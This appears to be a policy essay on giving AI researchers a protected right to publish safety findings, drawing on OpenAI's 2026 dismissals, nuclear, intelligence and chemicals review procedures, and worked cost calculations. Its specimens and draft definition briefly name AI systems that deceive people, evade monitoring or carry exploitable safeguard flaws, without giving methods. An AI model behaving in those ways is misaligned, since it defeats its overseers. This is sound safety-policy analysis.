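Two of the researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact there. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

In its first statement, OpenAI accused three researchers of handling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The researchers published a letter a week later, and on 9 October the company replied that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had disclosed. It denied retaliation and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were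 fired over safety warnings* (2026).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, give a separate account of each case. Korbak had to talk to METR as part of his job, and they write that OpenAI was developing its policies for that investigation as it went along. Balesni was coordinating work among companies on keeping AI models monitorable. He kept his managers informed, they write, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to end her access. The department did not, and she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

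All three deny being The Information's source for its article on Astra's architecture. They also mention a rumour that they shared a memo meant for the board, and say OpenAI never raised that allegation with them.

OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed disagree about the reasons for the dismissals and about the rules. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, without linking the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The company says the researchers violated "clear policies", while the researchers say that conduct the company considered normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next.

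ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's statement of 9 October did not specify what information was involved. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) later reported that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, were set to delete automatically. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

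Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They asked for answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

OpenAI may have a sound case. A company that discovers a leak has reason not to describe the leaked material in public, and employees who delete their messages make suspicion harder to clear up. But people also use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy. If Balesni removed the sensitive details from a document, as he says in his defence, neither he nor OpenAI can settle alone whether the rest was still confidential. An independent adjudicator, a person or body that decides whether a disputed finding is protected, could compare the two versions and hear both sides. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes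 that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

### Six possible adjudicators

A good adjudicator would be independent of both sides, understand the research, see the secret material, decide quickly and be able to enforce its decision. None of the obvious candidates does well on all five.

| Adjudicator | Independence | Expertise | Access to secrets | Speed | Power to bind |
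|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research managers | Very low | High | Full | Days or weeks | Strong within the company |
| Board committee | Low to moderate | Varies | Full, if it asks | Weeks | Can overrule managers |
| Outside evaluator | Moderate | High | What the company allows | Weeks | None without a contract or law |
| Regulator | High from the company | Needs specialist staff | Can demand it by law | Months | Strong, subject to appeal |
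| Arbitrator | Moderate to high | The parties can choose it | Under a confidentiality order | Months | Strong, with little appeal |
| Court | High | Depends on witnesses | Under seal | Often years | Strongest |

Research managers already review papers before publication. They know which results are new and which details competitors have, so they can clear uncontroversial papers faster than anyone else. But they answer to executives whose products a paper may hurt. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what it considered appropriate to publish. Managers could still make the first decision under a publication right, as long as someone else makes the final decision.

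A board committee is further from the product teams and can overrule them. The three OpenAI researchers addressed their letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, among other bodies. But they wrote after the dismissals, when the committee could only reconsider a decision already made. Directors also meet infrequently and get much of their information about a technical dispute from the managers involved in it.

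Outside evaluators have expertise and some independence from the company, but the company can decline to invite them back. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post about the results. METR has had freer terms elsewhere, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission to publish its own findings would have little power to order that company to release someone else's. A law could give evaluators that power and require that they be paid from a common fund, so that no single developer controlled their income.

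A regulator can demand documents and apply the same rule to every company, which matters when several developers' models have the same flaw. It would need staff who can read a paper on model training, and frontier developers can pay those people far more than a regulator can. The government may also have its own interest in the case, for example if its armed forces use the model.

Arbitration is a private hearing before someone both sides accept. The parties could choose an AI scientist, or a panel with a scientist and a lawyer, and keep secret material out of public view. Courts seldom overturn an arbitrator's ruling. But a frontier developer might appear before the same arbitrators many times and a researcher only once, which gives the arbitrators a reason to keep the company's goodwill. Because the rulings are private, later researchers also can't learn from them which findings are protected.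 Grassley's AI whistleblower bill would stop employers from forcing such claims into arbitration.

Courts have the most independence and power, but judges rarely know the science. In 1979 the US government asked a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Scientists gave him conflicting sworn statements about how much the article would help a country build one. He blocked the article, and the government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information.

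A court is better suited to hearing appeals than to deciding every case, because few disputes about an AI paper would be handled as urgently as the Pentagon Papers case. In 1971, the Supreme Court ruled on the papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, 17 days after the *New York Times* printed the first extracts.

### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, has a formal procedure for technical staff who disagree with an official position. The agency calls their objections differing professional opinions.

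1. The employee first tries to settle the matter informally. Staff whose approval a document needs can also refuse to agree to it and attach their reasons.
2. If that fails, the employee files a written opinion that describes the agency's position, the objection and the likely consequences if the agency does nothing.
3. A programme manager checks that the issue falls within the procedure, and a senior manager appoints a panel, normally of three people. The employee can propose names for one of the places.
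4. The panel interviews people, studies the evidence and makes recommendations. The head of the relevant office then issues a written decision. The agency has aimed to reach this point within about four months.
5. The employee can appeal, usually to the agency's executive director for operations, its most senior career official.
6. When the case is over, the employee can ask the agency to publish the record, apart from anything the law keeps confidential.

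Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013 to argue that the plant should shut down until its operator showed that the equipment could withstand shaking from nearby faults. The agency rejected his appeal in September 2014, more than a year after he filed. By then the Associated Press had obtained and reported his opinion. The agency published the case file, so outsiders could read Peck's reasoning alongside the agency's answer. The case suggests that the four-month target is hard to meet when the science is complicated, though one case is not enough to tell how often dissenters succeed.

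Two features of the NRC's procedure would transfer well to AI companies. Letting the employee help choose the panel makes it harder to dismiss as biased towards managers, and requiring a written answer makes the organisation engage with the technical argument. Leaving the final decision to the organisation's own leaders is less suitable for a company. The NRC has no competitors and exists to protect the public, so its leaders have less reason than a company's executives to prefer secrecy. A frontier developer that copied the procedure would need to give the panel's conclusion more force or allow an appeal to someone outside the company.

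### Prepublication review of intelligence staff

American intelligence agencies have reviewed their employees' writing before publication for decades. Staff with access to secrets sign an agreement when they join, and must submit books and articles on related subjects for review even after they leave. Reviewers remove classified information, and the author can negotiate over wording, appeal within the agency and then sue.

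The Supreme Court endorsed this system in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The court still ruled, six to three, that he had broken his agreement and must hand over all his profits.

A publication right could include a milder version of this rule, under which a researcher who never gave the company a chance to object would lose some protection, even if the paper did report a real safety finding. That would encourage researchers to use the procedure, but it would be fair only if the procedure worked. Taking the profits would be pointless, since scientists earn nothing directly from most papers.

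In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court held that the CIA had to respond within 30 days to a manuscript submitted for review, and that the author could ask a court to review its decision. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), another appeals court held that judges must check whether the CIA had good reason to classify the passages it cut, while giving weight to the agency's explanation. An author can therefore win in principle, but the officials opposing the author know more about the classified material than the judge does.

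Five former officials and military personnel challenged the system in *Edgar v. Haines*, complaining of vague standards, long delays and reviewers with too much discretion. One of them, the former investigator Mark Fallon, had waited about eight months for the Defense Department to clear a book on the torture of detainees, and reviewers then demanded more than a hundred cuts. A federal appeals court ruled against the five in 2021, finding the restrictions reasonable under *Snepp*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

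Review delays have probably grown because the workload has grown. The CIA's review board received a few dozen submissions a year in the late 1970s and more than 8,000 a year by the mid-2010s. A review body for AI papers might face similar growth if researchers submitted every blog post and conference talk to be safe. Fees or a short form for routine cases could help, though fees would most burden the researchers who most need protection.

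Intelligence reviewers also have an advantage that AI reviewers would lack. Before anyone writes about classified information, a government official has had to identify the damage that disclosing it could do, and the document has often been marked as classified. A frontier developer can call nearly everything confidential and give its reasons only when someone asks to publish.

### Deadlines in chemicals law and university contracts

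A chemical company generally has to justify a confidentiality claim when it submits the information to the Environmental Protection Agency, including by explaining why disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position. Within 90 days, the agency must review most claims that hide a chemical's identity and a sample of at least a quarter of the others. If it rejects a claim, it normally gives the company 30 days' notice before releasing the information. If the company sues in federal court during that time, the agency must wait for the ruling before it can release anything.

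Companies have lost at least part of their claim in about 39% of decided cases, so an independent official who can read the secret material disagrees with them fairly often, even after they have had to give reasons. The process also protects companies from the agency's mistakes, because they can go to court before any information is released. But if the agency misses its deadline, the claim stands and the information stays secret.

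University research contracts usually favour the author. A company that pays for a study commonly gets about 30 days to read a draft. It can ask the researchers to remove confidential information it supplied, and can ask for a further delay, often 30 to 60 days, to apply for a patent. When the time runs out, the researchers can publish, and nobody has to decide whether the paper is important, well written or a safety finding.

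Without a fixed time limit, a company can block a paper for years. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, found that the thyroid drug Synthroid was equivalent to cheaper versions in a study that Synthroid's maker had paid for. Her contract forbade publication without the company's written consent, and she withdrew the paper from a leading medical journal in January 1995 after the company threatened legal action. The company said the study was flawed. The journal published it in 1997. Dong's result closely resembles specimen C, the finding that a company's model is less safe than a rival's. A time limit would have let other scientists judge the alleged flaws much sooner.

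Fixed periods don't eliminate delay. Blumenthal, Campbell and colleagues (1997) surveyed 2,167 university scientists for *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* and found that about 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Patent applications were the most common reason, but 28% of those who had delayed said they wanted to slow the spread of undesired results. The survey covered all kinds of research, including work with no company sponsor, so the figures do not measure how often sponsors break their time limits.

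The university clause would also need rewriting for a frontier developer. A sponsor can ask for its own information to be removed because the university's researchers created the rest of the paper. An AI company owns almost everything in its employee's paper, from the model to the test results, so if it could remove all its confidential information, it could remove nearly the whole paper. The deadline could easily be copied, but the rule would still need to define what the company may remove before then.

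### Burden of proof and the default rule

Even a careful adjudicator will find the evidence on some papers evenly balanced, and the burden of proof then determines which side loses. If nobody decides in time, the default rule determines whether the researcher can publish the disputed paper or the company can keep it secret. A law can combine either burden with either default. The EPA, for example, makes a company justify keeping information secret, but the information stays secret if officials miss the deadline.

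It usually makes sense to put the burden of proof on the side that holds the evidence. The researcher can explain why the result matters for safety, and a reasonable belief that it does might be enough at this stage. Only the company knows which competitors lack a technique and how much it spent to develop it, so the company should have to show what harm disclosing each passage would do. Neither side could then win just by calling the material safety-related or confidential.

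Disputes over dismissal need a further rule because an employer can claim an unrelated reason. Under California's general whistleblower statute, an employee must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. If the three OpenAI researchers met the first requirement, the company would have to produce evidence to meet the second, and a general reference to broken trust would not be enough.

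The choice of default rule can be written as a comparison of expected costs. Let p be the chance that a disputed paper is a true safety finding, H the harm of suppressing one and C the cost of wrongly releasing a paper that is not. Withholding by default costs pH on average and publishing by default costs (1 − p)C. Publishing is therefore better when

pH > (1 − p)C

which is the same as p > C/(H + C). If the two mistakes are equally costly, publishing is better whenever the paper is more likely than not to be a safety finding.

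Suppose a researcher wants to publish an analysis of a training method, but the company says it is a capability paper. Let p = 0.6, H = 10 and C = 20, which are invented values, with harm in arbitrary units.

- Withholding costs 0.6 × 10 = 6.
- Publishing costs 0.4 × 20 = 8.

The paper should stay secret by default, even though it is probably a safety finding, because p would have to exceed about 67% to justify publishing. If the author removes the most valuable settings, C falls to 8, but the paper also becomes less useful, so H falls to 7. The expected harm is then 4.2 from withholding and 3.2 from publishing, so the default should be to publish. A law could apply a different default to a redacted version than to the full text.

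The formula assumes that releasing a true safety finding does no harm, which is wrong for specimen B, the training method that reduces deception and also raises general performance. If releasing the redacted paper would harm the company by 3 units even when it is a true safety finding, suppressing it does a net harm of only 7 − 3 = 4. The expected harm of withholding is then 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, compared with 3.2 for releasing, so withholding is better again. A right might still protect such a paper on principle, but the arithmetic alone would not support it.

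A short delay does less harm than permanent suppression. Leaving aside the extra harm of permanent suppression, suppose that each month of delay does 1 unit of harm if the redacted paper is a true safety finding. Waiting t months for a correct ruling then does 0.6t units of harm on average, while publishing at once does 3.2. Waiting is better if the ruling takes less than about 5.3 months. This supports a rule that keeps the paper secret during a short review and lets the author publish if the review overruns. The company would also have a reason to cooperate, since it would no longer benefit from delay.

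The value of p would change once people knew the rule. If researchers could publish whenever the adjudicator was late, some would submit capability papers with a weak safety argument and hope for a backlog. Suppose this lowered p to 0.4 in the redacted example. The expected loss would then be 2.8 from withholding and 4.8 from publishing, so the example would no longer justify the rule. Revoking protection for bad-faith claims would discourage some of these submissions, and a quick first check could remove the obvious cases.

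Some values of C are so large that no realistic p justifies publication by default. Working instructions for a biological weapon are the clearest example, and the instructions in specimen A should stay secret until someone qualified has read them. A law could allow publication by default when the company's objection is commercial, and require withholding by default when the company identifies a specific hazard. To discourage pretexts, the law could require a senior executive to certify the hazard, with penalties for a false claim. A similar rule seems to have discouraged pretextual trade secret claims in the US pollution register.

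### Would expert judges agree?

All of these procedures depend on adjudicators who can tell a safety finding from other research. No one has measured how well experts do this under a legal definition, but a study of a related task gives some idea. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for safety research. The models chose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs, and their choices were compared with expert labels. The best model matched the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and about 50% for guessing.

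Judges had to assess each proposal's merit, not its category. All the proposals concerned safety, so a judge could score well without being able to tell safety research from other research. Classifying papers might be easier because many capability papers make no claim to be about safety, but those papers would seldom reach an adjudicator. The disputed ones would be more like specimens B and D. The 77% figure is therefore a rough guide to how much trained people differ on questions of judgement in this field, and the figure for disputed papers could be higher or lower.

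A panel should do better than one judge. Suppose that each of three judges is right 77% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.77³ + 3 × 0.77² × 0.23 ≈ 0.87

The majority of the three judges would be right about 87% of the time if their errors were independent, which is doubtful. Judges from a small field will often have trained in the same places and read the same papers, and some will have worked for the same companies. They would also receive the same documents, so if the company left out an important fact, all three might make the same mistake. Some papers are also misleading because they discuss risk prominently when their result mainly improves performance.

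Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of disputed papers are easy and each judge gets them right 95% of the time. The other 30% are misleading, and each judge gets them right only 35% of the time. A single judge is then right 77% of the time overall. A majority of three is right on about 99% of the easy papers but only 28% of the misleading ones, or about 78% overall. The two extra judges add almost nothing because voting raises accuracy on papers that judges tend to get right and lowers it on papers they tend to get wrong.

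Varying the judges' backgrounds would help more than adding judges. A panel might include an engineer who could tell what a competitor would gain, a safety researcher who could assess the finding and someone used to weighing evidence. Letting each side nominate one member, as the nuclear regulator partly does, would add some variety. Judges could also write down their opinions before discussing a case, so that the most confident member does not decide it for everyone. None of this guarantees agreement. The advisers who had read one of the H5N1 bird flu papers in full still split 12 to 6.

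Using AI models as judges would save time, and a company could run them on secret papers without showing the text to outsiders. But AI judges have performed poorly so far. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Letting a frontier developer's own model rule on whether the developer had to publish would also create a conflict of interest.

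Even imperfect judges could be worth having. Suppose there are 100 disputes like the one over the redacted paper above, 60 of them involving true safety findings, with H = 7 and C = 8. Publishing all the papers would result in a loss of 40 × 8 = 320 units, and withholding them all would result in a loss of 60 × 7 = 420. With a single judge who is wrong 23% of the time on both kinds of paper, the loss would be 0.23 × (420 + 320), or about 170. With three such judges deciding independently by majority vote, it would be about 100. With these values of H and C, a judge would need to be right only about 57% of the time to do better than publishing everything.

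That calculation totals the harm across many papers, but a researcher has only one paper at stake. If the judge has a 23% chance of getting it wrong, a researcher who publishes before the ruling seriously risks their career. They could avoid most of that risk by asking for a ruling first, if the law guaranteed an answer by a fixed date and protected anyone who relied on it.

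## Whether any definition survives use

A researcher who asks for a ruling needs a definition that the adjudicator can use to reach one. Critics can argue that no definition will work because safety findings overlap with everything else a company learns, the boundary is too vague to rely on, or people will relabel their work to suit themselves.

### Overlap

The argument from overlap has four steps.

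1. A publication right must separate safety findings from capability and commercial findings.
2. Most important safety findings are also capability or commercial findings.
3. If the right covers every finding that bears on safety, it covers nearly everything a frontier developer learns. If it excludes every finding with capability or commercial value, it covers nearly nothing.
4. So no boundary gives researchers a useful right.

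The evidence for so much overlap is mixed, since only about half of the safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* closely tracked general capability. Commercial overlap is probably wider, because almost any result about a product can affect sales. But specimen C, the finding that the company's model is less safe than a rival's, would hurt sales without giving the rival anything to build.

The main mistake in the argument is the assumption that each finding belongs to only one category. A toxicity study is both a safety study and a valuable commercial document, and the US Congress dealt with that by deciding which interest takes priority for each part. A publication right could rank interests in the same way. Instructions that help someone do serious harm would stay out of the paper. Results about harm would go in, even if the company lost customers as a result. Methods that a competitor could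 use would stay out unless withholding them would put people in serious danger.

This ranking gives an answer even for specimen B, the training method that reduces deception and raises general performance. The author could report how far deception fell, but the method would probably stay secret. Many safety researchers would dislike that answer, but they would be objecting to the order of priorities, which a legislature can change. Some of the difficulty would remain, because judges would have to interpret the ranking's term "serious danger", but they would be considering particular passages, with evidence about each one.

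### Vagueness

The argument from vagueness is harder to answer.

1. Every definition of a safety finding has borderline cases.
2. A borderline case has no right answer until someone with authority gives one.
3. Researchers must decide what to do before then, and they cannot rely on a rule that gives no answer.
4. So the right fails the people who need it.

Borderline cases are unavoidable. The legal philosopher Endicott (1997) argued in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* that nobody can remove all vagueness from law. Suppose everyone agrees that a method counts as a safety finding if it reduces deception and leaves general capability unchanged. Surely it would still count if it also raised capability by a hundredth of a point. But after 3,000 such steps the method raises capability by 30 points, and by the same reasoning it is still only a safety finding. A fixed cut-off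 would prevent this, but its position would be arbitrary.

Philosophers disagree about whether borderline cases have right answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, Ronald Dworkin thought that questions of legal rights almost always have one, while H. L. A. Hart thought that the law sometimes leaves judges a choice. The dispute makes little difference to a researcher, who can't rely on a right answer that nobody can discover before publication.

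The encyclopedia's main example is a British case from 1951, *Garner v Burr*. Parliament had made it an offence to use a "vehicle" on a road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on a chicken coop and pulled it behind his tractor. Magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they didn't think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed, because the rule was partly meant to protect road surfaces and iron wheels damage them. A stated purpose can help to settle a borderline case. For instance, if a publication right were meant to warn other developers of shared dangers, that purpose would favour covering specimen D, the architecture that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. But Burr had to choose his wheels before either court ruled, and the two courts read the same word differently.

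Vague standards can still guide people. Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, discusses an Ohio law that required drivers to keep to a "reasonable" speed. He argues that such a standard guides drivers by making them work out what is appropriate in the circumstances. Waldron (2016), in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, adds that such standards work best when people have good reason to expect officials to read them the same way.

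AI researchers have less common ground than drivers and traffic police, who have long shared the roads. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many safety researchers would endorse the broad definition of the field, which includes any work aimed at reducing harm from AI, but that they often treat topics that meet it as marginal or outside safety. A researcher's own sense of what is "relevant to safety" is therefore a poor guide to how a judge would apply the phrase, so on Waldron's condition it would be a bad rule by itself.

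The dismissals at OpenAI show how uncertainty about a company's norms can affect its staff. Korbak and colleagues say they followed OpenAI's norms at the time, and warned that if those norms can shift so suddenly, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI maintains that its policies were clear.

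In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the US Supreme Court said that laws must give people a "reasonable opportunity to know what is prohibited" and give officials explicit standards to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Yet the court upheld a ban on any "noise or diversion" that disrupted a school. The words were broad, but they applied only to disruption of a school, which people can usually recognise. This vagueness doctrine limits what governments may prohibit, so it would not apply directly to an employment contract. The case still suggests that a broad term is tolerable when the law ties it to something observable.

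### Rules, standards and the cost of each

Vagueness also affects how much work a law takes to write and apply. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, with standards, whose content judges supply afterwards. A speed limit is a rule and "reasonable speed" is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, while standards usually take more work to use, both for people deciding what to do and for judges. Rules therefore make most sense for conduct that happens often, because the effort saved at each use helps make up for the extra drafting.

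Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detailed rule about AI findings takes 400 days of expert work to write and one day to apply to each paper. A standard takes 100 days to write and four days per paper. For n papers the totals are

rule: 400 + n  
standard: 100 + 4n

and they are equal at n = 100. If the rule lasts for 500 papers, it costs 900 days against 2,100 for the standard. If new kinds of model make it obsolete after 30 papers, it costs 430 days against 220.

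A frontier developer tests dangerous abilities and safeguards all the time, so rules suit the findings from those tests. Warnings about a new architecture are rare and take unpredictable forms, so a standard suits them better. Kaplow also points out that people follow the law more closely when they can easily learn what it requires, which matters a great deal to a researcher without a lawyer.

A standard can become more like a rule as decisions accumulate, provided the adjudicator explains them. US chemicals officials must give written reasons when they reject a confidentiality claim, according to EPA, but their approvals have often lacked detail. EDF, a campaign group, examined 667 early decisions and found that 608 contained the same sentence, stating that the company had met the requirements. Rulings like these would not help a researcher work out which findings qualify for protection.

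The law can also protect researchers who misjudge whether a finding qualifies. If Hart was right, a judge who decides a case the law leaves open gives the parties duties they did not clearly have when they acted. A publication right could shield researchers from punishment for a reasonable mistake, so that they could rely on it without being sure how a judge would rule. The company would still be harmed if its secret had already come out, which is a good reason to require a ruling before publication in doubtful cases.

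So the argument from vagueness succeeds against a bare standard, but not against one with clear examples, published rulings and protection for reasonable mistakes. How well such a standard would work depends on how many papers are borderline, which nobody has measured.

### Relabelling

Once protection depends on the word "safety", researchers have a reason to apply it to capability work, and companies have a reason to describe safety work as product development. The adjudicator has to decide using documents that one side or the other wrote. On this argument, if both sides keep adjusting their labels, the category will eventually have little to do with safety.

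Companies have responded this way to a tax policy in China. The government gives large tax cuts to companies whose spending on research and development passes a threshold. Chen, Liu and colleagues' *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* estimates that 24.2% of reported research spending was other expenses relabeled as research. One sign of this was that companies' other expenses dropped noticeably at the threshold.

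By the same estimate, about three-quarters of the reported research was real. The economists conclude that modest benefits to other companies would be enough to justify the programme. Relabelling made the policy more expensive, but it didn't make the category meaningless. The percentage doesn't transfer to publication, because a company saves money directly by relabelling an expense, while a researcher who mislabels a finding gains only a paper and risks losing their job.

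Chemicals law is a closer comparison because it concerns disclosure. Companies overclaim there too, but the apparent rate also depends on the reviewers. Officials approved 91% of cases in full in EDF's early sample, but only about 61% of all the cases EPA had decided by April 2025. The later cases may have been weaker or the reviewers stricter, and the totals can't show which.

Companies can also limit whom a definition covers by moving people instead of changing labels. In August 2026, Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics feared that the team would lose access and independence. Nothing suggests that Google was avoiding a disclosure rule, but if a publication right had covered only "research staff" or "the AI laboratory", a reorganisation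 like this could have left the team without that right.

The best defence is for the adjudicator to judge a paper by what its experiments found and ignore its title, its keywords and the author's department. Adding a page about risk would then not qualify a capability paper for protection. An author could still add one small safety experiment to a large capability paper, in which case the right should cover that experiment and leave the rest under the company's control.

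Penalties also help, but how large they must be depends on how often officials check claims. Suppose a false claim of secrecy is worth 10 units to a company, officials review a quarter of claims, and they recognise 80% of the false ones they review. The chance of being caught is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the penalty must exceed 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 to make the claim unprofitable. If officials review every disputed claim, the penalty need only exceed 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5. A penalty that deters a frontier developer would ruin an individual, so for researchers, losing protection makes more sense as a sanction. It should apply only to people who knew their claim was false, or honest researchers will stay silent too.

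Advance rulings remove much of the temptation for researchers to mislabel their work, because a false label is exposed before anyone reads the paper. They do less to restrain a company that dislikes the right to disclose, which can stop funding certain studies or tell staff to report results orally so that no paper exists. No definition can protect a study that never took place, and outsiders would struggle to notice that it was missing.

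### Four drafting patterns

A drafter can combine these remedies with any of four basic patterns.

| Pattern | Sample wording | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | "Results of tests for weapons help, deception or escape" | Easy to predict | Misses dangers the drafters did not foresee |
| Open standard | "Any finding relevant to safety" | Covers new dangers | Judges read it differently |
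| List with a catch-all | "These results, and others of a similar kind" | Clear for common findings, flexible for rare ones | "Similar" needs interpretation |
| Rebuttable presumption | "Any safety result, unless the company shows otherwise" | Makes the side with the evidence produce it | Covers too much without a test for entry |

With a closed list, whoever writes the list decides which findings qualify. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of where research on race falls within AI, adopted the meaning of "safety" that dominates frontier developers' safety frameworks. Under that meaning, studies of social bias in language models count as ethics unless they treat bias mainly as a frontier-safety problem. The study acknowledges that its finding that race research is classified as ethics is therefore "partly true by construction". A legislature that copied its list from company frameworks would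 let companies decide in advance which embarrassing results to exclude.

Numerical thresholds can make a definition look more exact than it is. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for a leading AI conference, defines the claims for which authors should supply evidence. To make review less subjective, it counts a model as "frontier" if its training used more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the European and Californian thresholds. A model of any size also counts if the paper presents evidence of dangerous abilities. Reviewers can use the figures to decide which models qualify, but they must still judge the claim. The proposal covers assertions that a model is safe enough, not test scores alone, so a disclosure right that used the same wording might exclude the failure rate in specimen F.

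An open-ended standard works better when courts have already interpreted it. Sayidali and colleagues defend "substantial and specific danger" partly because federal law has used the phrase for decades, a history that "relevant to safety" lacks. Standards that weigh the harm a disclosure would do to a company also encourage the company to exaggerate, since only it knows how large that harm would be.

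Courts often limit a catch-all to things that resemble the items listed before it. This makes a list with a catch-all more predictable than an open standard, and it means the listed items are worth choosing carefully. A drafter can also add a presumption to such a list, because a presumption only determines who must prove what.

### An illustrative definition

The following wording combines a list, a catch-all and a presumption with the ranking of interests described above. It is an illustration, not an existing proposal.

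1. **Listed findings.** The right covers the result of any test of whether an AI model helps people do serious harm, deceives people, evades control or monitoring, or treats people unfairly. It also covers results on how well a safeguard or training method prevents these things. Tests that find nothing count.
2. **Catch-all.** The right covers any other result that gives a competent expert good grounds to believe that an AI system could cause harm of a similar kind.
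3. **Supporting detail.** A finding includes whatever readers need to interpret the result, including the name of the model.
4. **Hazards.** The company may remove a passage that would give readers a specific new ability to do serious harm, for as long as the hazard lasts.
5. **Secrets.** The company may remove a passage that would help a competitor build a more capable model, unless readers need it to protect people from serious danger. Embarrassment and lost sales are not grounds for removal.
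6. **Procedure.** The author submits the paper and explains which clause covers it. The company has 30 days to object, with evidence for each passage. An independent panel rules within 60 more days and publishes its reasons. It treats the finding as protected unless the company shows otherwise. If the panel is late, the author may publish without the passages that the company has identified under clauses 4 and 5.
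7. **Good faith.** Titles, team names and motives do not affect the ruling. The company may not punish an author who follows the procedure and makes a reasonable mistake. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim loses protection or pays a penalty.

The specimen findings would come out roughly as follows.

| Specimen | Likely result | What could divide judges |
|---|---|---|
| A. Model helps with a weapon | The author reports how much it helps; the instructions stay out | How much of the testing technique readers need |
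| B. Training method reduces deception | The author reports the reduction; the method probably stays out | Whether the deception is a serious danger |
| C. Model is less safe than a rival's | The author publishes both scores | Very little, if the paper explains any unequal access |
| D. Architecture makes reasoning harder to monitor | The author describes the general cause; the design stays out | How general the description must be |
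| E. Product displaces workers | Probably not covered | Whether losing a job is harm "of a similar kind" |
| F. Safeguard has an exploitable flaw | The author reports the failure rate now; the attack stays out at least until repair | Whether the repair is good enough |

Judges would disagree about specimens B, D and E for different reasons. The disagreement over E is the easiest to resolve, because a legislature could include or exclude effects on employment in one sentence. Passing that sentence would be politically difficult, but researchers would then know whether the definition covered those effects.

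Judges could disagree about how much of the design the author may reveal in Specimen D. One might let the author write that the model does more hidden computation between written words, while another might think this phrase already reveals the design. Published rulings would narrow the disagreement, as they have for other vague terms, but the first few researchers would have little guidance.

More careful drafting would not help much with specimen B. One judge could hold that deceptive AI agents already put people in serious danger, so other developers need the method. Another could accept the same evidence but want proof of a particular danger before giving a company's training method to its competitors. Both would understand the clause but disagree about how much commercial loss a safety gain is worth.

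### Scoring the illustration

The illustration does best on coverage. Specimens A, C and F clearly qualify, and so do null results, while a paper on cheaper training does not. The illustration is also fairly predictable for routine tests, because an author can compare the paper with the list. For papers like B and D, an author could predict that some results would qualify, but not which passages would survive.

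Nobody knows how often independent judges would agree, but a legislature could find out before passing the law by giving two panels the same set of real papers. It would have to allow for agreement by luck. If each panel classed 80% of the papers as protected and chose them at random, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Suppose they actually agreed on 84%. The share of the possible improvement over chance would be

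(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

which is much less impressive than 84% sounds. The test should include plenty of papers like B and D, since easy papers would inflate the score.

The definition is fairly hard to evade by relabelling research, because labels and departments do not count, but it can't make a company run a study. An author waits at most 90 days before being able to publish something, which is quick enough for most warnings but too slow for an urgent one, which would have to go to a regulator in the meantime. If the panel has too few qualified members to meet the deadline, authors will regularly publish without a ruling.

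### Doing without the category

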